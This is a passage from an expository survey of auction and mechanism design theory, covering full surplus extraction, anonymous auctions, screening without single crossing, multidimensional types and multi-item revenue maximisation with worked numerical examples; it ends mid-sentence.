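A bidder who reports 10 also makes a side bet: she pays 30 if her rival reports 100 and receives 15 if he reports 10. If her value is 10, her rival's value is 100 with probability 1/3, so the bet's expected payoff is −10 + 10 = 0. If her value is 100, that probability is 2/3, and she loses 15 on average from the bet. Reporting 10 would also let her buy the object for 10 with probability 1/6, an expected gain of 15, so she gains nothing overall by lying. The object always goes to a bidder who values it most, and the seller earns the expected highest value, 70, compared with 40 in a second-price auction.

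*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) characterises exactly when the seller can extract the full surplus, both in Bayes-Nash equilibrium and in dominant strategies. In the example, the seller can do so in dominant strategies by running a second-price auction and also charging each bidder 60 if her rival reports 100 and paying her 30 if he reports 10. This charge does not depend on her own report, so it gives her no reason to lie. It averages 0 for a bidder with value 10 and 30 for a bidder with value 100, which equals each bidder's expected profit from the auction.

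With more types, each type needs a side bet that is fair to her and unfavourable to every other type. Such bets exist if no type's beliefs about her rivals are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, a condition called convex independence. If her beliefs were such an average, a bet that lost money for each of the other types would lose money for her too. The seller can raise the stakes enough to offset any gain from lying, so the chance of winning no longer has to rise with type. With stakes five times as large, the seller in Myerson's example could sell to the bidder with the lower value whenever the values differ. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the result to infinitely many types in 1992, with bidders keeping an arbitrarily small profit, as *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) recounts.

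Few economists regard these auctions as practical. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) lists risk aversion, limited liability, budget constraints, collusion and competition among the reasons that full extraction may fail. Limited liability matters most when correlation is weak, because the side bets must then be large. If the probability of each matching pair were 0.26 and of each mixed pair 0.24, a bidder who values the object at 10 would have to accept a side bet with a possible loss of about 281 and a possible gain of about 259. Myerson's auction also has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the seller pays them 20 in total. If the seller cannot pay the bidders, the most it can earn in his example is 66⅔, by selling only to bidders who report 100.

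Another objection to full surplus extraction, noted in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), is that both the seller and the bidders must know the exact distribution. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the result to the assumption that a bidder's beliefs about others reveal her own value. If two bidders valued the object at 10 and 100 but had the same beliefs, any side bet would be worth the same to both. Heifetz and Neeman show that full extraction is typically impossible in a broader family of distributions that allows for such bidders.

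### Screening without single crossing

Single crossing is natural when one object is for sale, because the same increase in the chance of winning is worth more to someone with a higher value. It can fail when a seller offers different qualities or quantities. Schottmüller (2015), in *Adverse selection without single crossing*, gives the example of an airline whose business travellers value the first units of quality, such as legroom and internet access, more than luxury travellers do, but value further comforts less.

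Suppose that a unit of quality is worth 1 to a poor traveller and 3 to a luxury traveller. For a business traveller, the first two units are worth 5 each and later units 2 each. The airline sets prices so that the business traveller is indifferent between business class and economy, and the luxury traveller is indifferent between first class and business class:

| Traveller's profit | Economy (quality 1, price 1) | Business class (quality 3, price 8) | First class (quality 5, price 14) |
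|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| Business | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Luxury | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No traveller gains by moving to a neighbouring class, but the luxury traveller prefers economy to first class. Business class costs 7 more than economy because a business traveller values the improvement at 7, while a luxury traveller values it at only 6. The airline must therefore cut the first-class price to 13. It would also want to improve economy class, which reduces the premium that business travellers will pay for business class. With single crossing, a seller lowers quality for all but the highest type, but here the extra constraint raises it. Schottmüller suggests that this could explain insurance plans that cover more than is efficient.

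In general, let v(q, θ) be the value of quantity q to type θ, and let v_qθ be the rate at which the value of an extra unit rises with the type. A rule q(θ) is implementable if and only if, for every pair of types θ₁ and θ₂,

∫ from θ₁ to θ₂ ∫ from q(θ₁) to q(θ) of v_qθ(x, θ) dx dθ ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is what type θ₂ gains by choosing her own contract instead of θ₁'s. If v_qθ is always positive, the condition holds whenever q rises with θ. If v_qθ changes sign, a rule can satisfy the condition for neighbouring types but violate it for distant ones.

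Without single crossing, also called the Spence-Mirrlees condition, the quantity in an implementable rule may also fall as the type rises, as Araujo and Moreira (2010) showed in *Adverse selection problems without the Spence-Mirrlees condition*. Two separate types may then choose the same quantity, but only if an extra unit is worth the same to both.

Araujo, Parra and Vieira (2026), in *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing*, study a family of examples, one of which has a simple solution. A firm's type θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and its payoff from quantity q, before payments, is θ(q² − q)/2 + q + θ. Apart from terms that depend only on θ or only on q, this is θ(q − 1/2)²/2. The monotonicity theorem therefore applies to the distance between q and 1/2, which must never fall as θ rises. Three types, from lowest to highest, could get quantities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, but not 0.1, 0.5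 and 0.6.

After allowing for the profit left to the firm, the buyer would like type θ to produce θ, and loses (q − θ)²/2 if it produces q instead. That rule is not implementable for types below 1/2, because their quantities would approach 1/2 as the type rises. The best implementable rule gives all types below 1/2 a quantity of about 0.293, types from 1/2 to 0.707 a quantity of 0.707, and higher types their own θ. The jump in quantity at 1/2 does not make imitation more attractive, because both quantities are equally far from 1/2.

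When the quantity at which v_qθ changes sign depends on the type, no such change of variable is available. Araujo and colleagues find candidate rules for these cases and prove them optimal among all implementable rules by attaching weights to the pairs of types whose constraints bind. Schottmüller had reported a contract for a procurement example in his paper, and in 2022 Araujo and other co-authors presented a better one without proving it optimal. Araujo and colleagues use the new method to prove that the 2022 contract is optimal. They also give a condition that fills a gap in Schottmüller's proof that the optimal rule has no jumps.

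## What anonymous rules can and cannot prevent

Suppose one bidder has values up to 1 and a stronger bidder has values up to 2. Myerson's optimal auction earns the seller 0.646 on average, but it openly handicaps the stronger bidder. A second-price auction with the same reserve price for both earns at most 0.557 on average, with a reserve of 0.75. Many public sellers must treat all bidders alike, and economists long believed that this ruled out the optimal auction. John Riley and William Samuelson wrote in 1981 that the optimal auction "violates the principle of buyer anonymity". Deb and Pai (2017) proved in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* that an anonymous auction can earn as much as Myerson's.

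### One payment rule, two expected payments

Deb and Pai consider auctions in which each bidder submits one number, the highest bid above a reserve wins, and payments depend on the bids but not on who made them. The seller may use what she knows about the distributions of values to choose the payment rule. Values are private and independent, and bidders are risk-neutral.

In their example, a strong bidder's value is uniform between 2 and 4 and a weak bidder's is uniform between 1 and 2. The strong bidder's virtual value, 2v − 4, is therefore uniform between 0 and 4, and the weak bidder's, 2v − 2, is uniform between 0 and 2. The seller wants each bidder to bid her virtual value, because the highest bidder is then the one who would win Myerson's auction. The weak bidder then wins a quarter of the time, although she always values the object less.

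The payment formula from the last section gives each bidder's expected payment. For a bid b of at most 2, it is P_s = b + b²/8 for the strong bidder and P_w = b/4 + b²/16 for the weak one. A bid of 1 must therefore cost the strong bidder 1.125 on average and the weak bidder 0.3125, under a rule that cannot depend on who is bidding.

Let a bidder who bids b against a rival's bid b′ pay

a(b) + c(b) · h(b′),

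where h(b′) is 1 if the rival bids at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The strong bidder's rival bids at least 1 half the time, and the weak bidder's rival does so three quarters of the time. The expected payments are correct if

a(b) + ½·c(b) = P_s(b) and a(b) + ¾·c(b) = P_w(b).

Solving these two linear equations gives a(b) = 5b/2 + b²/4 and c(b) = −3b − b²/4. A bidder who bids 1 pays 2.75 if her rival bids less than 1 and receives 0.50 if he bids more. The strong bidder pays half the time, so her average payment is (2.75 − 0.50)/2 = 1.125. The weak bidder pays only a quarter of the time, so her average payment is 0.3125.

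A bid above 2 costs a flat 2.50, which is more than the object can be worth to the weak bidder. Any other bid gives a bidder what she would get by misreporting her value in Myerson's auction, where she cannot gain by doing so. Bidding one's virtual value is therefore an equilibrium. The seller earns 2.17 on average, compared with 2 from a second-price auction with the best reserve.

The payment rule works like the side bets that Cremer and McLean used to extract bidders' profits. Values are independent here, but the two bidders face different opponents, so the same bet on the opponent's bid is worth more to the weak bidder than to the strong one.

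With n bidders, the seller needs n events whose probabilities differ enough between bidders to make the n equations solvable. One such event is that a randomly chosen rival bids below some threshold, and another is that two randomly chosen rivals both do. Deb and Pai prove that suitable events always exist if all bidders have different bid distributions.

### Awarding the object by rank

The argument covers every rule that uses a nondecreasing function to convert each bidder's value into an index and gives the object to the bidder with the highest positive index. The index is the value itself in an efficient auction and the virtual value, ironed if necessary, in Myerson's auction. A subsidy for a disadvantaged bidder adds a fixed amount or a percentage to her value. Deb and Pai show that an anonymous auction can produce the outcome of such a rule unless two bidders have the same distribution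 of bids but must pay different amounts for the same bid.

Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 1 and 2, and the seller wants to subsidise the weaker bidder's bid by exactly 1. The weaker bidder with value x then ties with the stronger bidder with value 1 + x, and each wins with probability x. Truthful reporting requires the weaker bidder to pay x²/2 on average and the stronger one x + x²/2. But the two face identical distributions of rival bids, so any anonymous rule charges them the same on average and cannot implement this subsidy.

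In every such exception, the index depends only on a value's rank within the bidder's own distribution, such as "higher than 70% of the values she might have had". Deb and Pai point out that Texas used this kind of criterion when it guaranteed places at the University of Texas to students in the top tenth of their own high school class.

The exceptions are rare in the sense that a slight change to the index functions removes them. With a subsidy of 1.01, an anonymous auction can produce the desired outcome, but only if payments vary enormously with the rival's bid. At a bid of 1.5 (counting the subsidy), the two expected payments must differ by about 0.49, while the two distributions of rival bids differ by only one percentage point. The payment for that bid must therefore vary by at least 49 as the rival's bid changes, although the object is never worth more than 2.

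### Further restrictions on payments

In Deb and Pai's example, a loser may have to pay and a winner may receive money. A bidder who bids 0.5 against 0.8 loses and pays 1.31, while one who bids 1.5 against 1.2 gets the object and 0.75 as well. A regulator could forbid such payments. Deb and Pai test several restrictions of this kind for two bidders, some of them in their online appendix. Four of them exclude the optimal auction in the example:

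| Requirement | Why the optimal auction violates it |
|---|---|
| Losers neither pay nor receive anything | When a bid of 2 wins, the losing bid is uniform between 0 and 2 whoever made it, so both bidders would pay the same average price. The strong bidder must pay 2.50 and the weak one 1.50. |
| A payment never falls when the rival bids more | The weak bidder faces higher bids, so she would pay at least as much as the strong bidder for the same bid. She must pay less. |
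| A payment never falls when the bidder's own bid rises | No range of bids is more than twice as likely to come from the weak bidder as from the strong one. Raising a bid from 0 to 1 can therefore cost the strong bidder at most twice as much as the weak one, but it must cost 3.6 times as much. |
| Losers pay nothing and winners never pay more than their value | The strong bidder with value 3 bids 2, always wins and must pay 2.50 on average. The weak bidder with value 2 makes the same bid, so the price cannot exceed 2. |

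The first requirement is weaker than the table suggests, because almost every index rule can still satisfy it. The example fails only because the two bid distributions are exactly proportional below 2. Violations of the two monotonicity requirements, however, can persist after small changes in the rule.

Requiring payments to vary continuously with bids does not rule out the example's outcome, because the seller can replace the jump at a rival bid of 1 with a steep slope. But the requirement can rule out an optimal auction with ironed virtual values. If a range of one bidder's types all make the same bid, a rival making that bid could raise it slightly and win much more often for almost the same payment.

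### Imitation perfection

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1. All these restrictions still allow the second-price auction, which has an equilibrium where one bidder always bids 1 and the others bid 0. The restrictions can stop a seller from maximising revenue without stopping an official from helping a friend. *Imitation Perfection* (Fugger, Gretschko and colleagues, 2020) gives an auction designed to help a friend. If only one person bids above 0, nobody pays. If several do, each of them pays her bid plus a penalty of 1. In one equilibrium, only the favourite bids above 0, so she gets the object for free.

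Fugger and colleagues propose a rule that prevents this. Whatever the bids, each bidder must have been able to get almost the same result as any rival by bidding slightly more than that rival, if the rival bid higher, or slightly less, if the rival bid lower. The rule does not apply to imitating bidders who tie for the win. The auction with the penalty breaks the rule because a rival who outbids the favourite pays more than 1, while the favourite would have paid nothing. The second-price auction breaks it too. If the bids are 1 and 0, the winner pays 0, but the other bidder could have won only by paying 1.

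Fugger and colleagues assume that payments never fall as bids rise and that a bid of 0 costs nothing. They prove that, under these assumptions, an auction satisfies the rule if and only if each bidder's payment depends only on her own bid and whether she won, and varies continuously with that bid. First-price and all-pay auctions qualify. An official can check this by reading the auction's rules, without knowing the distributions of values or working out an equilibrium.

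In every equilibrium of such an auction, two bidders with the same value distribution and the same value expect the same profit. To see why, suppose Ann and Bob have the same value distribution, but Ann bids more than Bob over some range of values. At the top of the range, Bob could bid just above Ann, so his profit must be at least as high as hers. At the bottom, Ann could bid just below Bob, so her profit must be at least as high as his. Bob's profit must therefore rise at least as much as Ann's over the range. But a bidder's profit rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of winning, and Ann wins more often, so her profit must rise more than Bob's, which is a contradiction.

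When bidders have different distributions, Fugger and colleagues can only bound the difference in profit between two bidders with the same value v. The difference is at most Δ + Δ(v̄ − v), where v̄ is the highest possible value and Δ is half the largest gap between the two distribution functions. In the first-price auction where the weak bidder's values go up to 1 and the strong bidder's up to 2, Δ is 0.25, so the bound at a value of 1 is 0.5. At that value, the weak bidder's profit is 0.33 and the strong bidder's is 0.43. The seller can also still help a bidder by choosing the format, since the weak bidder earns 0.097 on average in the first-price auction and 0.083 in the all-pay auction.

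Imitation perfection costs the seller nothing if the bidders are symmetric and virtual values rise with true values, because a first-price auction with the right reserve price is then optimal. With asymmetric bidders, it rules out both efficiency and maximum revenue. An efficient auction requires bidders with equal values to make equal bids, but bidders who face different opponents will not want to do so if payments depend only on a bidder's own bid and whether she wins.

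### Mechanisms with other messages

Deb and Pai's result is harder to prove because it requires that the highest bid wins. If bidders could send any message, a seller could ask each one for her name and her value, favour whoever gives a particular name, and punish everyone if two people give the same name. The rules would treat a message the same way whoever sent it, and nobody would gain by using another bidder's name if the others were honest.

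Azrieli and Jain (2018), in *Symmetric mechanism design*, characterise the outcomes that symmetric mechanisms of any kind can produce, including in voting and in assigning several objects. They find that symmetry usually restricts the outcomes little in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but that symmetric mechanisms can produce only symmetric outcomes in dominant strategies. Chen and Knyazev (2023) is a short comment on the paper with the same title.

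The difference arises because a dominant strategy cannot depend on who the opponents are. If a message is best for one bidder with value v whatever the others send, it is also best for any other bidder with value v. In the name-giving mechanism, giving one's true name is not a dominant strategy, since someone whose rival lies about his name might do better to lie too. The argument assumes that each type has only one best message. Suppose two people each say "yes" or "no", and each receives a dollar if the other says "yes". Neither person's answer affects her own payoff, so both answers are always optimal, and the outcome is asymmetric if one person always says "yes" and the other always says "no".

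Anonymous rules can also give people unequal influence when no money changes hands. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) considers a homeowners' association voting on a project. Suppose two of the three members each gain 10 or lose 100, and the third gains or loses 1, all with equal probability. If the rule may only count votes, the best one requires unanimity and gives an expected total gain of 2.625.

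They can do better by reporting the size of their gains and losses. The association approves the project if all three reports are positive, or if they are 10, 10 and −1, in any order. It also approves after reports of 1, 1 and −100, or three reports of −100. Truthful members never send these last two, but including them removes any reason to misreport. The chance of approval is then a quarter whatever the third member reports. The other two members effectively decide between themselves, and the average total gain rises to 5. Azrieli and colleagues show that such rules can beat vote-counting with three or more members, but never with two. The rules depend on the exact distributions, and none of them work if truthfulness must be a dominant strategy.

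### Using the losing bids

A seller who accepts symmetric outcomes can still learn about the winner from the other bids. Chen and Knyazev (2025), in *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, study a second-price auction in which the highest bidder's reserve price depends on all the losing bids. Her own bid does not affect the price, so truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy. They prove that the best auction of this kind earns at least as much as any mechanism whose intended outcome is free of discrimination.

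Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0.5 and 2. A losing bid below 0.5 can come only from the weaker bidder, so the seller knows that the higher bidder is the stronger one, and the best reserve is 1. If the losing bid is between 0.5 and 0.75, either bidder may have made it, and the best reserve is 0.75. If the losing bid is above 0.75, the best price is the losing bid. With these prices the seller earns 0.701 on average, compared with 0.690 from the best fixed reserve and 0.778 from Myerson's auction.

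Chen and Knyazev report that a flexible reserve strictly beats any fixed one when bidders differ, but the gain depends on what the seller learns from losing bids. With values uniform from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, the seller learns the same thing about who made a losing bid whatever its size. The best reserve is then always 0.75, and the seller gains nothing from flexibility.

### Equal-treatment laws

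California and Michigan prohibit preferences by race, sex or ethnicity in public contracting, and firms have successfully challenged such preferences in US courts, as in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995). The World Trade Organization and the European Union require governments to treat suppliers equally. Some economists have argued against equal-treatment rules because favouring weaker firms can increase competition and save public money. Deb and Pai's theorem weakens that argument, since a government could in principle get the same savings from an anonymous auction. The theorem also implies that anonymity alone does not protect bidders from an official who wants to favour someone.

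In practice, an official would find it hard to use the theorem fully. The objections to Cremer and McLean's side bets apply here too, including limited budgets and the need to know the distributions of values. The auction may also have unintended equilibria, and a payment rule that rewards bidders for facing high bids would look odd to an auditor. Deb and Pai suggest that regulators could require simple formats, but note that simplicity has no formal definition. Favouritism can also enter before the bidding starts. When governments sell radio spectrum, dividing it into small blocks tends to favour established companies, because a new entrant needs several blocks to build a network.

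## When private information has several dimensions

A buyer choosing between two paintings has a value for each, and buyers with values (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) cannot be ranked as higher and lower types. When types are single numbers, a seller can implement exactly those allocation rules in which a higher type never has a lower chance of winning. In 1987, Jean-Charles Rochet found the condition that replaces this one when types have several dimensions.

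### Prices around a circle

Suppose a buyer is to get exactly one of three goods and has one of three types:

| Type | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Value of good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The seller wants A to get good 1, B to get good 2 and C to get good 3. A will choose good 1 only if good 2 costs at least 1 more than good 1. B will choose good 2 only if good 3 costs at least 1 more than good 2, and C will choose good 3 only if good 1 costs at least 1 more than good 3. Together, these conditions require good 1 to cost at least 3 more than itself, so no prices work. Prices do exist that work for any two of the types. If only A and B exist, for example, the seller can charge 0 for good 1 and 1 for good 2.

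In general, let a(t) list the chances with which type t gets each good, let p(t) be her payment, and let t·a be the value to type t of the chances a. Type t does not want to imitate type s if

p(t) − p(s) ≤ t·(a(t) − a(s)).

Adding these inequalities around a cycle of types t₁, t₂, …, tₖ and back to t₁ cancels the payments and leaves

Σ tᵢ·(a(tᵢ) − a(tᵢ₊₁)) ≥ 0, where tₖ₊₁ = t₁.

This is cyclic monotonicity, which means that passing the allocations around a circle of types never raises their total value. In the example, doing so raises the total from 6 to 9.

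Cyclic monotonicity is also sufficient. With finitely many types, we can construct payments that satisfy every inequality. Each inequality limits how much more type t can pay than type s. We set one type's payment to 0, and every other type's payment to the smallest sum of these limits along any chain from the first type to that type. If cyclic monotonicity failed, the limits around some cycle of types would add up to a negative number. There would then be no smallest sum, because a chain could keep lowering its total by repeating that cycle.

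Checking pairs of types is enough when types are single numbers. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that it is also enough when the rule chooses among finitely many outcomes without randomising and the types form a convex set, meaning that every average of two types is also a possible type. The three isolated types in the example do not form a convex set. If we add their average, a type who values each good at 5/3, checking pairs reveals the problem. If she gets good 1, swapping her allocation with C's raises their total value from 3⅔ to 4⅔. The same happens with A if she gets good 2 and with B if she gets good 3.

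Checking pairs of types is not enough for rules that use lotteries. Suppose a buyer's values for two goods are x and y, both between 0 and 1, and she gets good 1 with probability (1 + x − y)/2 and good 2 with probability (x + y)/2. For two types whose values differ by d and e, the pair condition requires (d² + e²)/2 to be at least 0, which is always true. But no payments make this rule truthful. *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias, 2014) states Rochet's theorem that a mechanism is truthful if and only if the buyer's profit is a convex function of her values whose slope in each value equals her chance of getting that good. Because both chances are slopes of the same function, raising y must change the chance of getting good 1 at the same rate as raising x changes the chance of getting good 2, but here the rates are −1/2 and 1/2.

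### The smallest hard problem

A seller has two goods and one buyer, whose values for them, x and y, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and who values the pair at x + y. Selling each good separately at its best price, 1/2, earns 0.5 on average. Selling only the pair at a price P of at most 1 earns P(1 − P²/2) on average, which is highest at P = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 and equals about 0.544. The total is more predictable, relative to its average, than either value alone, so one price suits more of the buyer's possible values.

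The seller can do slightly better by offering each good at a price p and the pair at a discounted price P. The payment is the value received minus the profit, so revenue is the average of x·∂u/∂x + y·∂u/∂y − u. Integrating by parts turns this into

∫ u(1, y) dy + ∫ u(x, 1) dx − 3 ∬ u(x, y) dx dy,

with all integrals running from 0 to 1. Revenue now depends only on the buyer's profit, which makes it easy to test a small price change.

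Suppose the seller raises all prices by a tiny amount ε. Everyone who buys loses ε in profit. All types with x = 1 or y = 1 buy something, so the first two terms fall by 2ε in total. The last term adds 3ε times the share of types who buy, so the effects cancel if two thirds of types buy.

Now suppose the seller raises only the price of good 1, by a small amount ε. This affects the types who buy good 1 alone, who have x above p and y below P − p. The first term falls by ε(P − p) and the last term rises by 3ε(1 − p)(P − p), so the two effects cancel at p = 2/3.

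The types who buy nothing form a square with sides of 2/3, minus a triangle cut off by the line x + y = P. Their area must be 1/3, so

4/9 − (4/3 − P)²/2 = 1/3,

which gives P = (4 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.862.

| Menu | Buy one good | Buy both | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good for 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.500 |
| Only the pair, for 0.816 | – | 67% | 0.544 |
| Each good for 0.667, the pair for 0.862 | 13% | 54% | 0.549 |

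These calculations find the best menu of this form. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved that it is also the best of all mechanisms, including those with lotteries, and solved the case of three goods. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias extended the result to six goods and conjecture that their mechanism is optimal for any number. With m goods, it sets the price of a bundle of r goods so that the r-dimensional volume of types who buy something from the bundle is r/(m + 1). For three goods, the prices are 0.75 for one, about 1.15 for two and about 1.23 for all three. With five goods, the price of four equals the price of five, so nobody buys four.

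### Why the formula does not generalise

With one good, a better offer to some type tempts only higher types, so the seller can calculate in advance how much profit she must leave them. With two goods, the types that an offer tempts can lie in several directions, and which of them matter depends on the rest of the menu. The best menu can therefore take very different forms. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2012), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, give three examples, in which each value of a good is equally likely and the goods' values are independent:

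| Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Best menu | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | Both for 3 | 2.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Each for 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | Both for 4, or a lottery for 2.5 | 2.625 |

The lottery gives the buyer good 1 for certain and good 2 with probability 1/2. It is worth 2.5 to a buyer with values (2, 1), and she pays 2.5 for it. It is also worth 2.5 to a buyer with values (1, 3), so at that price she has no reason to choose it over the pair. The best menu without a lottery earns 2.5.

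Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding the optimal mechanism is #P-hard, even for one buyer whose values are independent, with only two possible values for each good. This means the problem is at least as hard as counting solutions that are easy to check, such as the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a given total. The result covers every auction format, because they also count the work that bidders must do to find their equilibrium strategies. The problem is hard because a buyer of n goods has 2ⁿ possible types, while describing the problem takes only a few numbers per good. Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms*, showed that it stays #P-hard even if the seller knows that the best menu without lotteries consists of a price for each good and one price for all of them together.

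Simple menus still guarantee a fixed share of the optimum. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, prove that the optimal revenue from one buyer with independent values is at most 2.5 times the revenue from selling the goods separately or as one bundle, whichever is higher. The best published bound was 5.2 from 2015 until researchers at Google used an AI system to derive 3.52. Giannakopoulos and Hahn also construct a case where the ratio is 2.19. For two goods whose values have the same distribution, they show that the optimum is at most about 1.278 times the revenue from separate sale, and that no smaller bound is possible. In the uniform example, the ratio is about 1.10.

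### Exact solutions when values are high

The problem becomes easier if the buyer is sure to value a good highly. Suppose good 2 is worth between 10 and 11 and good 1 between 0 and 1. Raising the price of good 2 from 10 to 10 + ε brings in at most ε more, but it loses the sale with probability ε, which lowers expected revenue by about 10ε. So the seller should sell good 2 to everyone for 10 and sell good 1 at its usual price of 1/2. If both goods are worth between 10 and 11, however, a price of 20 + ε for the pair excludes only a share ε²/2 of types, so the seller should sell just the pair for slightly more than 20. Thirumulanathan (2026), in *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting*, proves both patterns for all independent values whose densities are smooth, positive and never fall. For such values, the seller gains nothing from lotteries once at least one good's lowest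 value is high enough.

Exact solutions are rarer with more than one bidder. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, found the first formula for the optimal auction with several bidders and several goods when values are independent, identically distributed and continuous. In their setting, each of two bidders has a value for each of two goods drawn uniformly between c and c + 1. If the seller must sell both goods, the optimal auction splits them only when each bidder's value for a different good exceeds the other bidder's value for it by more than 1/3. Otherwise, the bidder with the higher total value gets both. A bidder can buy one good for the other bidder's value for it plus 1/3, or both goods for the other bidder's total value.

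This auction earns 2c + 637/810, or about 2c + 0.786. Two separate second-price auctions would earn 2c + 0.667, and one second-price auction for the pair would earn 2c + 0.767. If the seller may keep the goods, the same auction with a reserve price on the pair is optimal whenever c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07. The reserve is slightly above 2c (about 20.05 when c = 10). Okada and Mikami checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. For smaller values of c, their proof covers only the case where the seller must sell.

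### What symmetry still buys

A linear program can find the best mechanism, with one variable for each bidder's chance of getting each good after each possible set of reports. Suppose 20 bidders each value two goods at either $5 or $10. Each bidder has one of four types, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sets of reports. If the bidders are interchangeable, the seller can treat them alike without losing revenue, as Daskalakis and Weinberg showed by averaging a mechanism over the bidders' positions. Then only the number of bidders of each type matters, and there are 1,771 ways to divide 20 bidders among four types.

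The same averaging works for interchangeable goods, but the symmetric mechanism may need lotteries. Daskalakis and Weinberg give the example of a buyer who wants only one of two goods and independently values each at 4 or 5 with equal probability. The best menu without lotteries charges 4 for one good and 5 for the other, which earns 4.25 on average. A symmetric menu earns the same by charging 4.5 for each good and 4 for a coin toss between them.

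When goods are interchangeable, the seller has fewer types to consider, but this alone does not reduce the number of ways each type can misreport. If a single buyer values each of 20 goods at either $5 or $10, there are 1,048,576 possible types. When the goods are interchangeable, only the number valued at $10 matters, so the seller needs to specify outcomes for just 21 kinds of buyer. But each of these could still imitate any of the other 1,048,575 types.

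Daskalakis and Weinberg remove most of these constraints with a property they call strong monotonicity, which means that a buyer's chance of getting a good she values more is at least as high as her chance of getting one she values less. If it were lower, she could swap the two goods in her report, and a mechanism that treats the goods alike would swap her chances of getting them and charge the same price. She therefore never gains from a report that reverses her ranking of the goods, so the seller needs to check only whether she would misstate how many goods she values at $10, which leaves 21 × 20 = 420 constraints.

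In general, their method finds the exact optimum in polynomial time if each good has a fixed number of possible values and either the number of goods or the number of bidders is also fixed. If values are continuous, it can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

Symmetry is also useful when the goods have different value distributions. *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019), by Pravesh Kothari and colleagues, considers a buyer who wants only one good. It treats menu options as the same if they differ only in the names of the goods. A menu with a quasi-polynomial number of distinct options (more than any polynomial in the number of goods, but far less than exponential) can earn as close to 100% of the optimal revenue as the seller likes. A cruder method, pricing all goods at the same virtual value, earns at least a quarter of the optimum.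 *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2026) credits this result to Shuchi Chawla, David Malec and Balasubramanian Sivan.

*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies auctions in which both bidders and goods are interchangeable but the number of possible values can grow. If truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy, finding the optimal auction is #P-hard even with one buyer and many goods, or with two goods and many buyers.

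If there are only two possible values, a low value a and a high value b, Liu and colleagues give the optimal auction explicitly. The difficult decision is what to do with the c goods that everyone values at a. They all go to the buyer with the most goods that she alone values at b, provided that

a − (b − a) · Pr[R > r] / (c · Pr[R = r])

is positive. Here r is the number of goods that she alone values at b, and R is the random number of high values she would have among c + r goods.

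The formula agrees with the first line of the table of examples, where one buyer values each of two goods at 1 or 2. If she values both at 1, then c = 2 and r = 0, and the expression is 1 − 0.75/0.5 = −0.5, so she gets nothing. If she values only one good at 2, then c = 1 and r = 1, and the expression is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so she gets both.

### When several numbers act as one

A type with several components can sometimes be treated as a single number. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a firm that assigns a task to one of several contractors and pays only if the task succeeds. Each contractor privately knows her cost of effort and her chance of success. She will work if the payment is at least her cost divided by her chance of success, so a contractor with cost 0.2 and a success chance of 0.5 has the same minimum payment, 0.4, as one with cost 0.36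 and a success chance of 0.9.

With one task, only the ratio of a contractor's cost to her chance of success matters for her incentives. A monotonicity theorem therefore holds again, requiring that a higher ratio never raise her chance of getting the task, and the firm's best mechanism resembles Myerson's auction. With several tasks, each contractor has one ratio per task, and different tasks can rank her types differently. Bollini and colleagues give an example in which no best mechanism exists, because the firm can always gain a little by making some assignments rarer and paying more for them.

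In the single-task problem, the firm earns as much when it requires dominant strategies as when it requires only Bayesian incentive compatibility. Manelli and Vincent had proved a similar equivalence for auctions in 2010. They showed that any Bayesian mechanism for selling one good to bidders with independent private values has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives every type the same expected payoff. Alex Gershkov and co-authors extended this in 2013 to other collective decisions in which each person's type is a single number and payoffs are linear in it.

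To see how such a replacement works, suppose that two bidders each have a low or a high value with equal probability, and that one of them always gets the object. The table gives bidder 1's chance of winning:

| Bidder 1's value | Original rule: rival low | Original rule: rival high | New rule: rival low | New rule: rival high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

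Under the original rule, bidder 1's average chance of winning rises with her value, from 0.5 to 0.75, so suitable payments make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible. But truthful reporting cannot be a dominant strategy, because when the rival's value is low, her chance falls as her own value rises. The new rule never lowers either bidder's chance when that bidder's own value rises, and it leaves every type's average chance unchanged.

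Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, determined exactly when such a replacement is always possible. Let u(t, x) be the utility of type t from prize x, with finitely many types and prizes. Choose any baseline type t₀ and baseline prize x₀, and define

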